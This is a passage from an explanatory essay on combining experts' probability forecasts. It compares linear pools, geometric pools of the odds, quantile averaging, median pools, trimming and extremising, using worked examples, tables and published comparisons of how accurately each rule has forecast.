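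The overdispersion theorem and the argument from the law of total probability make different assumptions about the experts, so they don't contradict each other. The theorem assumes that every expert is calibrated. If instead only one of three experts is right each time, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each is wrong two times out of three and their forecasts are overconfident on average. Their average squared error equals their average stated variance plus twice the disagreement, and the linear pool's variance is correct when errors are that large. So the choice between the arguments depends largely on whether experts are overconfident by about that much.

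### Updating on shared evidence

Another objection is that when everyone sees new evidence, the linear pool with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether the experts update their forecasts before the analyst pools them or the analyst pools first and then updates. Ideally, the order shouldn't matter, a requirement Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. The geometric pool meets it.

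Suppose 50 years pass without the event the three experts are forecasting. An analyst who pooled their forecasts at the start and then updated now expects to wait another 183 years, with an 8% chance of the event in the next ten. If the experts instead update before the analyst pools, their forecasts of the remaining wait don't change, because their hazard rates are constant. Pooling these forecasts with equal weights gives an average further wait of 75 years and a 44% chance of the event in the next ten.

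Dietrich and List warn that this gap lets someone influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

A defender who believes that one expert is right can reasonably answer that fifty quiet years are evidence about which expert that is, and that going back to equal weights throws the evidence away. If the analyst also updates the experts' weights by Bayes' rule, the two orders give the same forecast, so the linear pool is consistent, but its weights can't stay equal. A panel that surveys its members every year and counts them equally each time is making the second calculation, so its forecast may not lengthen as much as the linear pool requires.

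### Very small probabilities

The linear pool barely changes when one expert gives a tiny probability instead of a small one. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average is 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. An expert who says 0.1% may have strong evidence, and it would have almost no effect on the average.

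*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that extreme probabilities don't always come from strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives each sequence a chance of about one in a million, as anyone would for an ordinary coin. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, which is less extreme but would take much stronger evidence to justify.

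The essay adds that an unreliable expert can shift an average of probabilities by only a limited amount, while a single forecast close enough to zero can pull the geometric mean of the odds arbitrarily close to zero.

That protection works only when an expert's probability is too low. A commenter on the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100 and tickets look like a bargain. Someone replied that averaging would indeed be foolish there, but gave a case with the same numbers where it would be sensible. Ten people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine judge by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1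 in 10.

The 5-year and 200-year experts' probabilities of a wait longer than a century also differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. Whether it is sensible to average them depends on why the 200-year expert expects such a long wait, and we can't tell that from the probabilities.

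## The case for averaging log-probabilities

Defenders of the geometric pool treat each probability as a summary of evidence, and they measure evidence in logarithms because of Bayes' rule. New evidence multiplies the odds on an event by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so evidence of a given strength always moves the log-odds by the same amount. Lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% takes evidence of 11 to 1 against the event. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly as much, about 10 to 1, although the probability falls by only 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.

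Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance, which is a log-odds of −2.20. The table pools that forecast with a second expert's.

| Second expert's probability | Second expert's log-odds | Average log-odds | Pooled probability | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.40 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −4.55 | 1.0% | 5.05% |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | −5.70 | 0.33% | 5.005% |

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, use hurricane warnings to show when the choice of average matters. A 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may need no response, while a 10% chance could mean a mandatory evacuation. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, the plain average is 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. They argue that a calibrated model needs good evidence to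 reach a very low probability, so a model that does may deserve more influence.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case where this reasoning works. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert follows the news up to a random moment and reports the probability at that moment. All the experts are calibrated, but nobody knows who stopped last. Later forecasts tend to be more extreme, so averaging log-odds leans towards the better-informed experts. It beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The starting point matters, though, because if the probability had started at 1%, a forecast still near 1% could come from someone who had read little of the news.

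### Updating before or after pooling

External Bayesianity requires that pooling forecasts and then updating give the same result as updating and then pooling. The idea goes back to *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), in which Albert Madansky proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

The proof for the geometric pool takes one line. Let L(x) be the probability of the new evidence if the true value is x, and suppose the experts agree on L. Expert i's updated density is proportional to L(x) × fᵢ(x), so pooling the updated densities gives

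[L f₁ × L f₂ × L f₃]^(1/3) = L × [f₁ × f₂ × f₃]^(1/3)

The right-hand side is the old pool updated on the same evidence, because the cube root reduces the three factors of L to one. Unequal weights also work, provided they sum to 1. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that under certain regularity conditions no other pooling rule has this property.

Suppose the experts are at 10% and 1%, and new evidence favours the event by 4 to 1. If they update first, their forecasts rise to 30.8% and 3.9%, and the geometric mean of their new odds gives 11.8%. Pooling their original odds the same way gives 3.2%, which the evidence also raises to 11.8%. The plain average gives 17.3% if the experts update first and 18.9% if the analyst pools first.

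The experts must agree on how strongly the evidence bears on each outcome, and when they forecast dates, whether they agree can depend on the question. "No event in the first 50 years" rules out the same dates for every expert, so pooling their densities gives the same answer before or after updating on it. But if the question is whether the event will happen within a century, the 20-year expert thinks 50 quiet years are 13 times as likely if the answer is no as if it is yes, while the 200-year expert thinks they are 2.3 times as likely. Pooling those two experts' odds before updating therefore gives a different answer from pooling them after.

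### How the scoring rule leads to the pooling rule

Neyman and Roughgarden proved that each way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of pooling them. For a yes/no event, their method takes each expert's score if the event happens minus their score if it doesn't, averages these gaps, and finds the probability whose gap equals that average. With a squared-error penalty, a forecast of p has a gap of 2p − 1, so the method gives the plain average of the probabilities. With the logarithmic score, the gap is the log-odds, ln p − ln(1 − p), so the method gives the geometric mean of the odds.

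The matching pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over copying an expert chosen at random. The table shows the improvement for the experts at 1% and 10%. A negative number means a worse expected score than copying.

| Pooled forecast | Log score, event happens | Log score, event doesn't | Squared error, event happens | Squared error, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.041 | 0.004 |
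| 5.5% (plain average) | 0.553 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The geometric mean's improvement under the log score is the same whatever happens, as the plain average's is under squared error. This guarantees an improvement in the worst case but doesn't show which forecast is closer to the truth. For example, the plain average gets a much better log score than the geometric mean if the event happens.

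Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. A hurricane forecaster needs to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, which favours the log score. A campaign consultant looking for close races can treat those probabilities as the same, and may prefer squared error and the plain average.

### When the experts hold separate evidence

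Like the linear pool, an average of log-odds can't go beyond the most extreme forecast, so it is too moderate when experts have independent evidence pointing the same way. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, a 2026 paper on rules for combining probabilities, contrasts external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that everyone receives, with a requirement from Dietrich and List that the pool move by the full strength of evidence that only one expert receives. Averaging log-odds across two experts moves it only half as far, so the requirement leads to multiplying the odds instead.

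Multiplying needs a correction, because each expert's odds already include the starting odds. For a starting probability π and experts' odds o₁ and o₂, Tammet and colleagues give the combined odds as

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

The probability that experts start from can determine whether their combined forecast should be higher or lower than their individual forecasts. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 10%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence of 9 to 1 against the event, and together they should say 1.2%. If they started from 1%, each has found evidence of 11 to 1 in favour, and together they should say 55%. Averaging their probabilities or their log-probabilities gives 10% in both cases.

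Tammet and colleagues show what must be true of the experts for each rule to give the right probability:

- Averaging probabilities is right when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which, as in the Cambridge example.
- Multiplying odds, with the correction, is right when the experts are calibrated, started from the same probability, and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed.
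- The geometric pool is right when two experts have independent evidence but both state log-odds twice as large as it justifies. It is also right when they repeat the same evidence, or when the goal is the forecast that the average of two equal-sized samples would support.

Repeated evidence doesn't favour the geometric pool over the linear one, because calibrated experts with the same evidence and the same starting point give the same forecast, and both pools leave it unchanged. If experts overstate their evidence, averaging their log-odds corrects for this only when the overstatement matches the size of the panel. The average divides the sum of the log-odds by the number of experts, so with ten experts it would be right only if each overstated the log-odds tenfold.

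Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in *Geometric Pooling*. You see a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, someone else sees 30 heads in a different 100, and you both started with the same flat distribution over the coin's bias. The linear pool has two humps, near 70% and 30%, and puts very little probability near 50%, the share of heads in the combined data. The geometric pool in effect averages the two samples, so it has one hump, correctly centred on 50%. But the hump is too wide, because it matches what you would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, when together you have seen 100 in 200.

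Tammet and colleagues also simulated the loss from using the wrong rule, measured in bits per question. Losing one bit halves the wealth of someone who bets on the forecasts at even odds.

| How the two forecasts arose | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, calibrated | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
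| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The geometric mean is never the worst of the three, which is a fair reason to use it when you don't know how the forecasts arose. But its small loss in the first row is an average over many pairs of forecasts. If one case implies 10% and the other 0.1%, the right answer is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of 1.0% loses about 0.058 bits.

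### Extremising

Extremising means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%. It is a compromise between averaging and multiplying. In the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two experts who share all their evidence need a factor of 1 (no extremising). Experts with independent evidence need 2 if they are calibrated and 4 if they state only half the log-odds their evidence justifies. When each expert had one private observation and one that both had seen, the best factor was 1.2, but it still lost 0.044 bits per question. No single factor could remove this loss, because the right adjustment depends on the particular observations.

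Neyman and Roughgarden analysed extremising in another 2021 paper, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, under the assumption that each extra expert's information adds less than the last. They showed that averaging the estimates and then multiplying the average's distance from the starting estimate by a constant factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than averaging alone. For large panels the factor is about 1.73, the square root of 3. Their theorem concerns numerical estimates and squared error, so using the factor on log-odds is an extrapolation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this on forecasts by language models and found that the squared error rose by 1.7%.

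Many users also extremise away from 50%, whatever the starting probability. For the two experts who moved from 1% to 10%, extremising this way by a factor of 2 gives 1.2%, but the right answer is 55%.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which averaging and extremising both fail. Three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards and privately put the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. Every average of the two forecasts is 50%, and extremising leaves that unchanged. Multiplying the odds and correcting for the starting chance of one in three gives only 67%, because the two clues aren't independent. The assumption of diminishing returns also fails here, since the two clues together settle a question that either alone leaves open.

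### One zero is enough

If any expert gives an outcome zero probability, the geometric pool does too. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the pool in a way that makes the reason clear. It is the distribution p that minimises the average, over the experts, of

the sum over x of p(x) × ln[p(x)/pᵢ(x)]

If p gives any probability to an outcome that expert i has ruled out, this quantity is infinite, so the pool can cover only the outcomes that all the experts allow. In the earlier example, one expert is sure of 2030 to 2045 and the other of 2045 to 2060, so they have no geometric pool.

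The veto can cut off most of a tail even when no expert assigns zero probability. Suppose nine experts hold the 200-year forecast and one holds the 5-year forecast. The linear pool's 90% quantile is 439 years, close to the majority's 461. The geometric pool's 90% quantile is only 94 years, because the lone expert's hazard rate of 0.2 a year raises the average rate from 0.005 to 0.0245.

Such thin tails follow from a general theorem. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, which gives it a single peak and tails no heavier than an exponential's. Bell curves and exponentials are both log-concave. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) proved in *Combining probability distributions: Extending the logarithmic pooling approach* that the geometric pool of log-concave densities is always log-concave, and that no other pooling rule guarantees this. So if every expert's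 density is log-concave, the geometric pool can't have a long tail, however far apart the experts are.

A veto is sometimes right. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people with the same initial beliefs about two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. The only sequence both allow is heads then tails. The geometric pool correctly gives it 100%, while the linear pool gives it a third. The veto works here because each person's zeros come from observation. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the veto as useful protection for group members who strongly object to an outcome, which makes sense if the numbers partly express what the members want. But an expert who gives no probability to dates after 2060 has usually seen nothing that rules them out, and may have stopped thinking about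 them.

Analysts usually fix the problem by setting a floor on the probabilities experts can give. If nine experts give an event a 20% chance and a tenth gives it zero, the floor that replaces the zero then determines much of the result.

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 18.1% |
| 0.1% | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| One in a million | 6.7% | 18.0% |

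No expert chose the floor, yet changing it from the value in the first row to the value in the last more than halves the pooled probability. The effect is larger in a panel of three, where each expert has a third of the weight. The same was true of raising the 5-year expert's chance of a century-long wait to 1%. An analyst who uses a floor should report the results for several floors.

### Small probabilities and large stakes

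Ord's main objection to the geometric mean of odds concerns decisions. Suppose you can have a prize worth 10 for certain, or a chance at one worth 500. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the plain average of the probabilities, and about 5 using the geometric mean of the odds. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the geometric mean still makes the gamble worth only about 5 when the prize is 500,000. Ord finds that absurd, because if there is a one-half chance that the first expert is right, the gamble is worth about 25,000.

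A defender can answer that calibrated experts should almost never differ by a factor of a hundred million. If they do, one of them either has decisive evidence or has made a serious mistake. Someone who would really bet at a billion to one probably knows something, so the pooled forecast should be low. Ord replies that scientific experts often get such tiny probabilities from a calculation and don't allow for the chance that the model behind it is wrong, so the probabilities are only as trustworthy as the model.

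Another of Ord's examples shows that the result also depends on which quantity is pooled. Two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. Averaging the yearly chances gives 5.05%, or an expected lifetime of about 20 years, while the geometric mean of the yearly odds gives a chance of 1.0%, or about 96 years. If the two lifetime distributions are pooled instead, the linear pool has a mean of 505 years, the average of the two expected lifetimes, and the geometric pool has a mean of about 19. So neither rule is safe if you pool a yearly rate and then treat it as fixed, and anyone who cares about lifetimes should pool forecasts of lifetimes.

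By the end of the argument, both sides accepted the plain average when experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions, one of which is right. Supporters of the geometric mean still defended it, tentatively, but only for experts who have each weighed all the arguments, including one another's.

### Weights that never learn

Critics also reject external Bayesianity as a goal for a pool that weights experts equally, because equal weights ignore how well each expert predicted the new evidence.

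In the waiting-time example, the geometric pool with equal weights still gives an expected further wait of 11.8 years after 50 quiet years. If the analyst updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which gives the 200-year expert 90% of the total, the expected further wait rises to about 108 years. Pooling at the start and then updating still gives 11.8 years, so the reweighted pool is no longer externally Bayesian.

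A defender can say that the weights represent trust in someone's judgement across many questions, and that one surprise should change them only a little. That is reasonable if the expert had given the event a 10% or 20% chance. It is hard to maintain here, because the 5-year expert gave 50 quiet years a chance of 1 in 22,000.

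## The case for averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging suits people who think the linear pool is too wide but want to keep its mean. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) propose it for these reasons in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* Taylor and Meng explain that the shared mean matters because people often use a distribution's mean as their single best guess, and averaging experts' best guesses tends to work well. The geometric pool and the median pool don't generally keep the average of the experts' means.

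### One hump instead of two

Suppose two experts forecast the year of an event with bell curves, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. (Taylor and Meng use the same example in other units.) The linear pool has a hump near each centre and a dip at 2050. The quantile average is a single bell curve centred on 2050.

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
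|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 18 years | 10 years |
| Chance of a date between 2045 and 2055 | 14% | 38% |
| Chance of a date after 2070 | 15% | 2.3% |

Quantile averaging keeps the bell shape because bell curves form a location-scale family, which means that each one is the same standard curve moved to a centre m and stretched by a width s. If z(p) is the standard curve's quantile, each expert's quantile is m + s × z(p), and the average is

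Q(p) = (m₁ + m₂)/2 + z(p) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

The quantile average of several bell curves is another bell curve, with the average centre and the average width. Exponential curves differ only in how far they are stretched, so the quantile average of the three waiting-time forecasts is also exponential.

Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that this shape can make the quantile average the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident. The quantile average's density is three times the linear pool's at 2050 but about a fifteenth of it at 2080. Quantile averaging therefore does best when the outcome tends to fall between the experts' forecasts.

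Taylor and Meng proved that the quantile average, like the linear pool, never scores worse than the average expert on the continuous ranked probability score. This score in effect penalizes the forecast date at every probability level. The penalty grows linearly as the date moves away from the outcome in either direction, so the penalty for a date midway between two experts' dates is never more than the average of theirs.

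### When experts misplace the same curve

According to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026), averaging probabilities makes sense if you believe one of the experts is right. Averaging quantiles makes sense if you believe the experts' distributions are all uncertain estimates of one true distribution, so that the differences between them are sampling error.

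Psychologists have a similar problem with reaction times. If someone gets faster between two sessions, mixing the times from both distorts the shape of the distribution. Averaging the two sessions' quantiles preserves the shape if it was the same in both.

Suppose the date of an event varies around some centre with a standard deviation of 10 years, and every expert knows this. Each expert estimates the centre with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 15 years, and nobody has any other information about it. The average of n experts' estimates is then the best estimate of the centre, with an error variance of 225/n, so the right forecast has a variance of 100 + 225/n. The linear pool's variance is 100 + 225(n − 1)/n on average, and the quantile average's variance is always 100.

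| Number of experts | Right standard deviation | Linear pool, typically | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 years | 14.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 13.2 years | 15.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 11.1 years | 17.4 years | 10 years |
| 50 | 10.2 years | 17.9 years | 10 years |

As the panel learns more, the linear pool gets wider, while the quantile average becomes nearly right. But with only two experts, the linear pool has the right width on average, even though their disagreement is entirely error.

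These experts are overconfident because each ignores their own error in placing the centre. If they allowed for it, each would state a standard deviation of 18 years. With ten of them, the quantile average would also have a standard deviation of 18, and the linear pool would have about 23. The right figure would still be 11.1. So quantile averaging can also be too wide, but less so than the linear pool.

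Cooke recommends quantile averaging for interpolating between forecasts of different quantities, but not for combining forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose an expert expects a pollution plume to be 500 metres wide at 10 kilometres downwind, with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and 900 metres wide at 20 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. An analyst wants a distribution for the width at 15 kilometres. Averaging the probabilities gives a standard deviation of 255 metres, so the expert would seem less sure about the width at 15 kilometres than at 20. If both forecasts are bell curves, averaging the quantiles gives a mean of 700 metres and a standard deviation of 150 metres.

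### The harmonic mean and the shrinking variance

Cooke also shows what quantile averaging does to the experts' densities. The slope of a quantile function at probability p is one over the density at that quantile. Where an expert's probability is thinly spread, the date has to move further to take in another percentage point. Averaging the quantile functions averages their slopes, so

1 / h(Q(p)) = [1/f₁(Q₁(p)) + 1/f₂(Q₂(p)) + 1/f₃(Q₃(p))] / 3

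where h is the combined density. This makes h the harmonic mean of the experts' densities, with each density taken at that expert's own quantile.

A harmonic mean gives heavy weight to the smallest number. Cooke's example is 0.01 and 0.99, which have a plain average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.099 and a harmonic mean of 0.0198. At the medians of the three waiting-time forecasts, the densities are 10%, 2.5% and 0.25% a year. Their harmonic mean is 0.67%, which is why the 200-year expert dominates the quantile average.

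The formula gives no expert a veto over a date, even though it looks like a harsher version of the geometric pool, because it combines densities taken at different dates. In the example with two bell curves, each expert's density at their own median is 4% a year, so the combined density at 2050, the combined median, is also 4%, although each expert's density there is only 1.3%.

Another way of looking at the rule shows why its variance never exceeds the average of the experts' variances. Pick a percentile at random, read off each expert's date at that percentile, and average the dates. The result is a random draw from the quantile average. The experts' dates rise and fall together, but no two quantities can be more than perfectly correlated, so the standard deviation of the average can't exceed the average of the experts' standard deviations. Since disagreement only adds to the linear pool's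 variance, Cooke's variance-shrinkage law follows:

variance of the linear pool ≥ average of the experts' variances ≥ variance of the quantile average

The quantile average's variance equals the average of the experts' variances only if their curves have the same width and the same shape. The three waiting-time forecasts have the same shape, so the drop from an average variance of 13,475 to 5,625 comes entirely from their unequal widths. To isolate the effect of shape, Cooke takes a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the tenth power of that number, then rescales the two distributions to the same variance. Their quantile average has a variance 17% lower than the variance they share.

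### Confident experts who contradict each other

The width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' centres are, so two confident experts who contradict each other produce a confident forecast that neither holds. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles* has an invented example in which two experts estimate the chance that a dike fails in severe conditions. The linear pools in the table come from the course, and the quantile averages follow from the experts' answers.

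| Chance of failure | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Second expert | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2% | 46% | 90% |
| Quantile averaging, equal weights | 38.5% | 45% | 50% |
| Linear pool, 90% weight on the first expert | 2% | 6% | 86% |
| Quantile averaging, 90% weight on the first expert | 9.3% | 13% | 18% |

The equally weighted quantile average puts 90% of its probability between 38.5% and 50%, where each expert puts less than 5%. Even when the first expert gets 90% of the weight, the quantile average's median is above that expert's 95% quantile. The equally weighted linear pool also has a median where neither expert expects the answer, but the pool's range from 2% to 90% makes the uncertainty clear. According to the course, such a wide range is of little use to the people who have to decide.

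Howerton and colleagues found the same problem in simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of cases in a year. Two assumed that immunity lasts, and two assumed that it wears off, so people can catch the disease again. The linear pool had one hump at 500 to 1,000 cases, for outbreaks that died out, and another at 1,500 to 2,000, for a disease that persisted. The quantile average's second hump was at 1,000 to 1,500, between the two real possibilities. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

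For the number of cases in the worst week, the models differed mainly in their assumed rate of spread. Here quantile averaging scored better on 54% of the outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. Its defenders recommend it for these conditions.

A defender can therefore reply that we shouldn't treat the two dike experts' forecasts as noisy readings of the same curve, since the experts evidently have different models of the dike. Howerton and colleagues suggest that when forecasts fall into groups with similar assumptions, analysts may need one rule within groups and another across them. An analyst could average quantiles within each group, where the differences are probably error, and then average probabilities across the groups. This requires knowing each expert's assumptions, which can't be learned from a survey that collects only dates.

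### Enormous answers and the choice of scale

A waiting time has no upper limit, so one expert can move the quantile average as far as they like. In a panel of 1,000 people, one person who gives a median of a million years adds 1,000 years to the combined median, but can't move the linear pool's probability at any date by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Averaging the logarithms of the experts' waits reduces the problem. Changing the 200-year expert's mean wait to 200,000 years then makes the combined waits only ten times as long, instead of nearly 900 times. Another difficulty is that the result depends on whether we average the waits or their logarithms.

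| What the analyst averages at each probability level | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 52 years | 75 years |
| Logarithms of years | 18.8 years | 27 years |
| One over years | 8.2 years | 11.8 years |

All three results keep the experts' exponential shape, so preserving that shape isn't a reason to choose one scale over another. The linear pool gives a median of 13.8 years on every scale, because the probability that an event has happened by a given date doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the wait.

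The natural reply is to average on the scale where the experts' errors look like symmetric noise, which is probably the logarithmic scale for waits that differ by factors of 4 and 10. The combined mean then need not equal the average of the experts' means.

### Medians and trimming

Taking the median of the experts' curves removes the influence of extreme answers on any scale. Hora and colleagues proposed this method in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). With an odd number of experts, the analyst gets the same curve by taking the median probability at each date or the median date at each probability.

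The two versions agree because the median probability at year x is at least p exactly when more than half of the experts put the chance of the event by then at p or higher. Those same experts have a quantile at p of year x or earlier, so the median quantile at p is also no later than x. Taylor and Meng extended the result to medians taken along sloping lines. The equivalence fails with two experts because the median of two numbers is their average, so the median probability gives the linear pool and the median quantile gives the quantile average.

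Hora and colleagues found that if the experts are independent and well calibrated, the median pool is better calibrated than the linear pool. The median also limits the effect of one expert's blunder. Yu and colleagues show 26 forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States, of which 25 stayed below about 100,000 and one ran into the millions. They suggest that such outliers may come from software errors. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected these forecasts, began by averaging quantiles and switched to medians in July 2020.

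The drawback is that the median pool can ignore a large minority. Suppose five of nine experts hold the 20-year forecast and four hold the 200-year forecast. The median pool gives a 0.7% chance of waiting more than a century, and the linear pool gives 27%. If one expert switches from the 20-year to the 200-year forecast, the median pool jumps to 61%, while the linear pool rises only to 34%.

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, trim the linear pool by discarding some forecasts before averaging the rest. When a diverse panel makes the pool too wide, they recommend exterior trimming, which discards the highest and lowest forecasts. When the experts are overconfident and agree too closely, they recommend interior trimming, which discards the middle forecasts and widens the pool.

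The analyst can drop whole forecasts according to their means, or drop the highest and lowest probabilities separately at each value. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the second method with five forecasts of case numbers, the widest of which also has the highest centre. At 130 cases this forecast gives the lowest probability, so the method drops that probability, but at 100 cases the forecast's long lower tail puts its probability among the middle three, so the method keeps it.

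With only three experts, exterior trimming, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities, leaves the median pool. Dropping the middle probability instead leaves the average of the 5-year and 200-year forecasts, which gives a 30% chance of waiting more than a century. For long waits, exterior trimming discards the experts who produce the pooled tail, so it improves the forecast only if those experts are wrong.

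### Averaging along a slope

Taylor and Meng introduced angular combining, which averages the experts' CDFs along sloping lines. The analyst draws a line that falls from left to right, marks where it crosses each expert's CDF, and averages those points. Repeating this along parallel lines traces out the combined CDF. A horizontal line (0°) gives quantile averaging, and a vertical line (90°) gives the linear pool.

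A line that falls from 100% at year 0 to 0% at year 100 crosses the 5-year expert's curve at 89% in year 11, the 20-year expert's at 73% in year 26.5, and the 200-year expert's at 30% in year 70. The three points average to 64% in year 36. At year 36, the linear pool gives 67% and quantile averaging gives 38%.

The combined forecast has the same mean at every angle, and its variance is always lower than the linear pool's. If the experts' curves are symmetric, with a single peak and equal widths, the variance rises steadily with the angle. In Taylor and Meng's example with two bell curves, the second hump appears only above about 85°.

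The angle depends on how the analyst draws the graph, because stretching the horizontal axis tilts the lines. Taylor and Meng rescale the axis to a standard length. Yu and colleagues point out that a single outlying forecast can change this scale, so they measure angles against the quantiles of the linear pool instead.

Yu and colleagues also let the slope change along the curve, because averaging quantiles can work better in one part of a distribution and averaging probabilities in another. Their method, radial averaging, draws the lines as rays from one or more fixed points. Rays from the bottom right-hand corner of the graph are nearly level where they cross the early part of the curves and nearly upright where they cross the late part. The result is close to quantile averaging for early dates and to the linear pool for late ones. The rays must not cross one another between the experts'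 curves, which guarantees that the combined CDF never falls.

With other positions for the fixed points, radial averaging can produce a narrower forecast than quantile averaging or a wider one than the linear pool. An analyst who has a record of past forecasts and outcomes can choose the angle or the fixed points that would have scored best. A panel forecasting a single event has no such record, so the analyst has to use judgement.

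## Which rule has forecast more accurately

Researchers have compared the pooling rules on economic surveys, expert panels, Covid deaths, electricity prices and yes/no questions. Each of the three main rules has beaten the others on some of these.

### Economic surveys

The best-known evidence for quantile averaging comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for ranges of US growth and inflation. According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the quantile average beat the linear pool on these forecasts, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

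Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data through 2023, using the continuous ranked probability score. Quantile averaging scored 1.4% better than the linear pool for inflation and 0.2% worse for growth. They also compared the rules on the European Central Bank's survey, which began in 1999 and has about 50 forecasters a quarter. Quantile averaging did worse there on all three variables, by 1.3% for growth, 1.6% for inflation and 2.9% for unemployment.

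These surveys contain less evidence than they seem to. The US inflation data cover 221 quarterly surveys but only 56 outcomes, because economists forecast each calendar year's inflation four times. Gaps of 1% or 2% between the rules could easily be chance.

### Expert panels with test questions

Cooke compared three ways of combining experts in 49 studies with 530 experts. In each study, the experts answered the study's main questions and between 7 and 21 test questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts knew but the experts didn't.

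Each expert gets two scores from the test questions, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Experts usually state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit those shares at least as badly. If an expert answers ten questions, and one true value falls below the 5% quantile and two fall above the 95% quantile, the score is about 0.31. With two below and three above, it is about 0.014. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over the plausible range.

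Cooke's performance weighting is a linear pool that weights each expert in proportion to the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off can get zero weight. Even with twice the informativeness, the expert with five misses would get about an eleventh of the weight of the expert with three.

| | Linear pool, performance weights | Linear pool, equal weights | Quantile averaging |
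|---|---|---|---|
| Studies where the test rejects accuracy at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Studies where it does so at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average statistical accuracy | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average informativeness | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average product of the two | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Studies where it has the highest product | 40 | 5 | 4 |

Performance weighting has an unfair advantage in this table because Cooke calculated the weights from the same questions he used for scoring. The comparison between equal weights and quantile averaging doesn't have that problem. Quantile averaging failed so often because most of the experts were overconfident. Only 140 of the 530 passed the 5% test on their own, and averaging the experts' quantiles produced ranges about as narrow as the individual experts' ranges.

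The test is much better at catching forecasts that are too narrow than forecasts that are too wide. If all ten true values fall inside the 90% range, five on each side of the median, the score is 0.55 no matter how wide the range is. With 20 questions split the same way, it is still 0.24. The two rejections for equal weights therefore show that the linear pool was rarely too narrow, but give little evidence about whether it was too wide. The informativeness score does penalize its excess width, which is why the two rules have nearly the same average product. The linear pool still has the higher product in about two-thirds of the studies.

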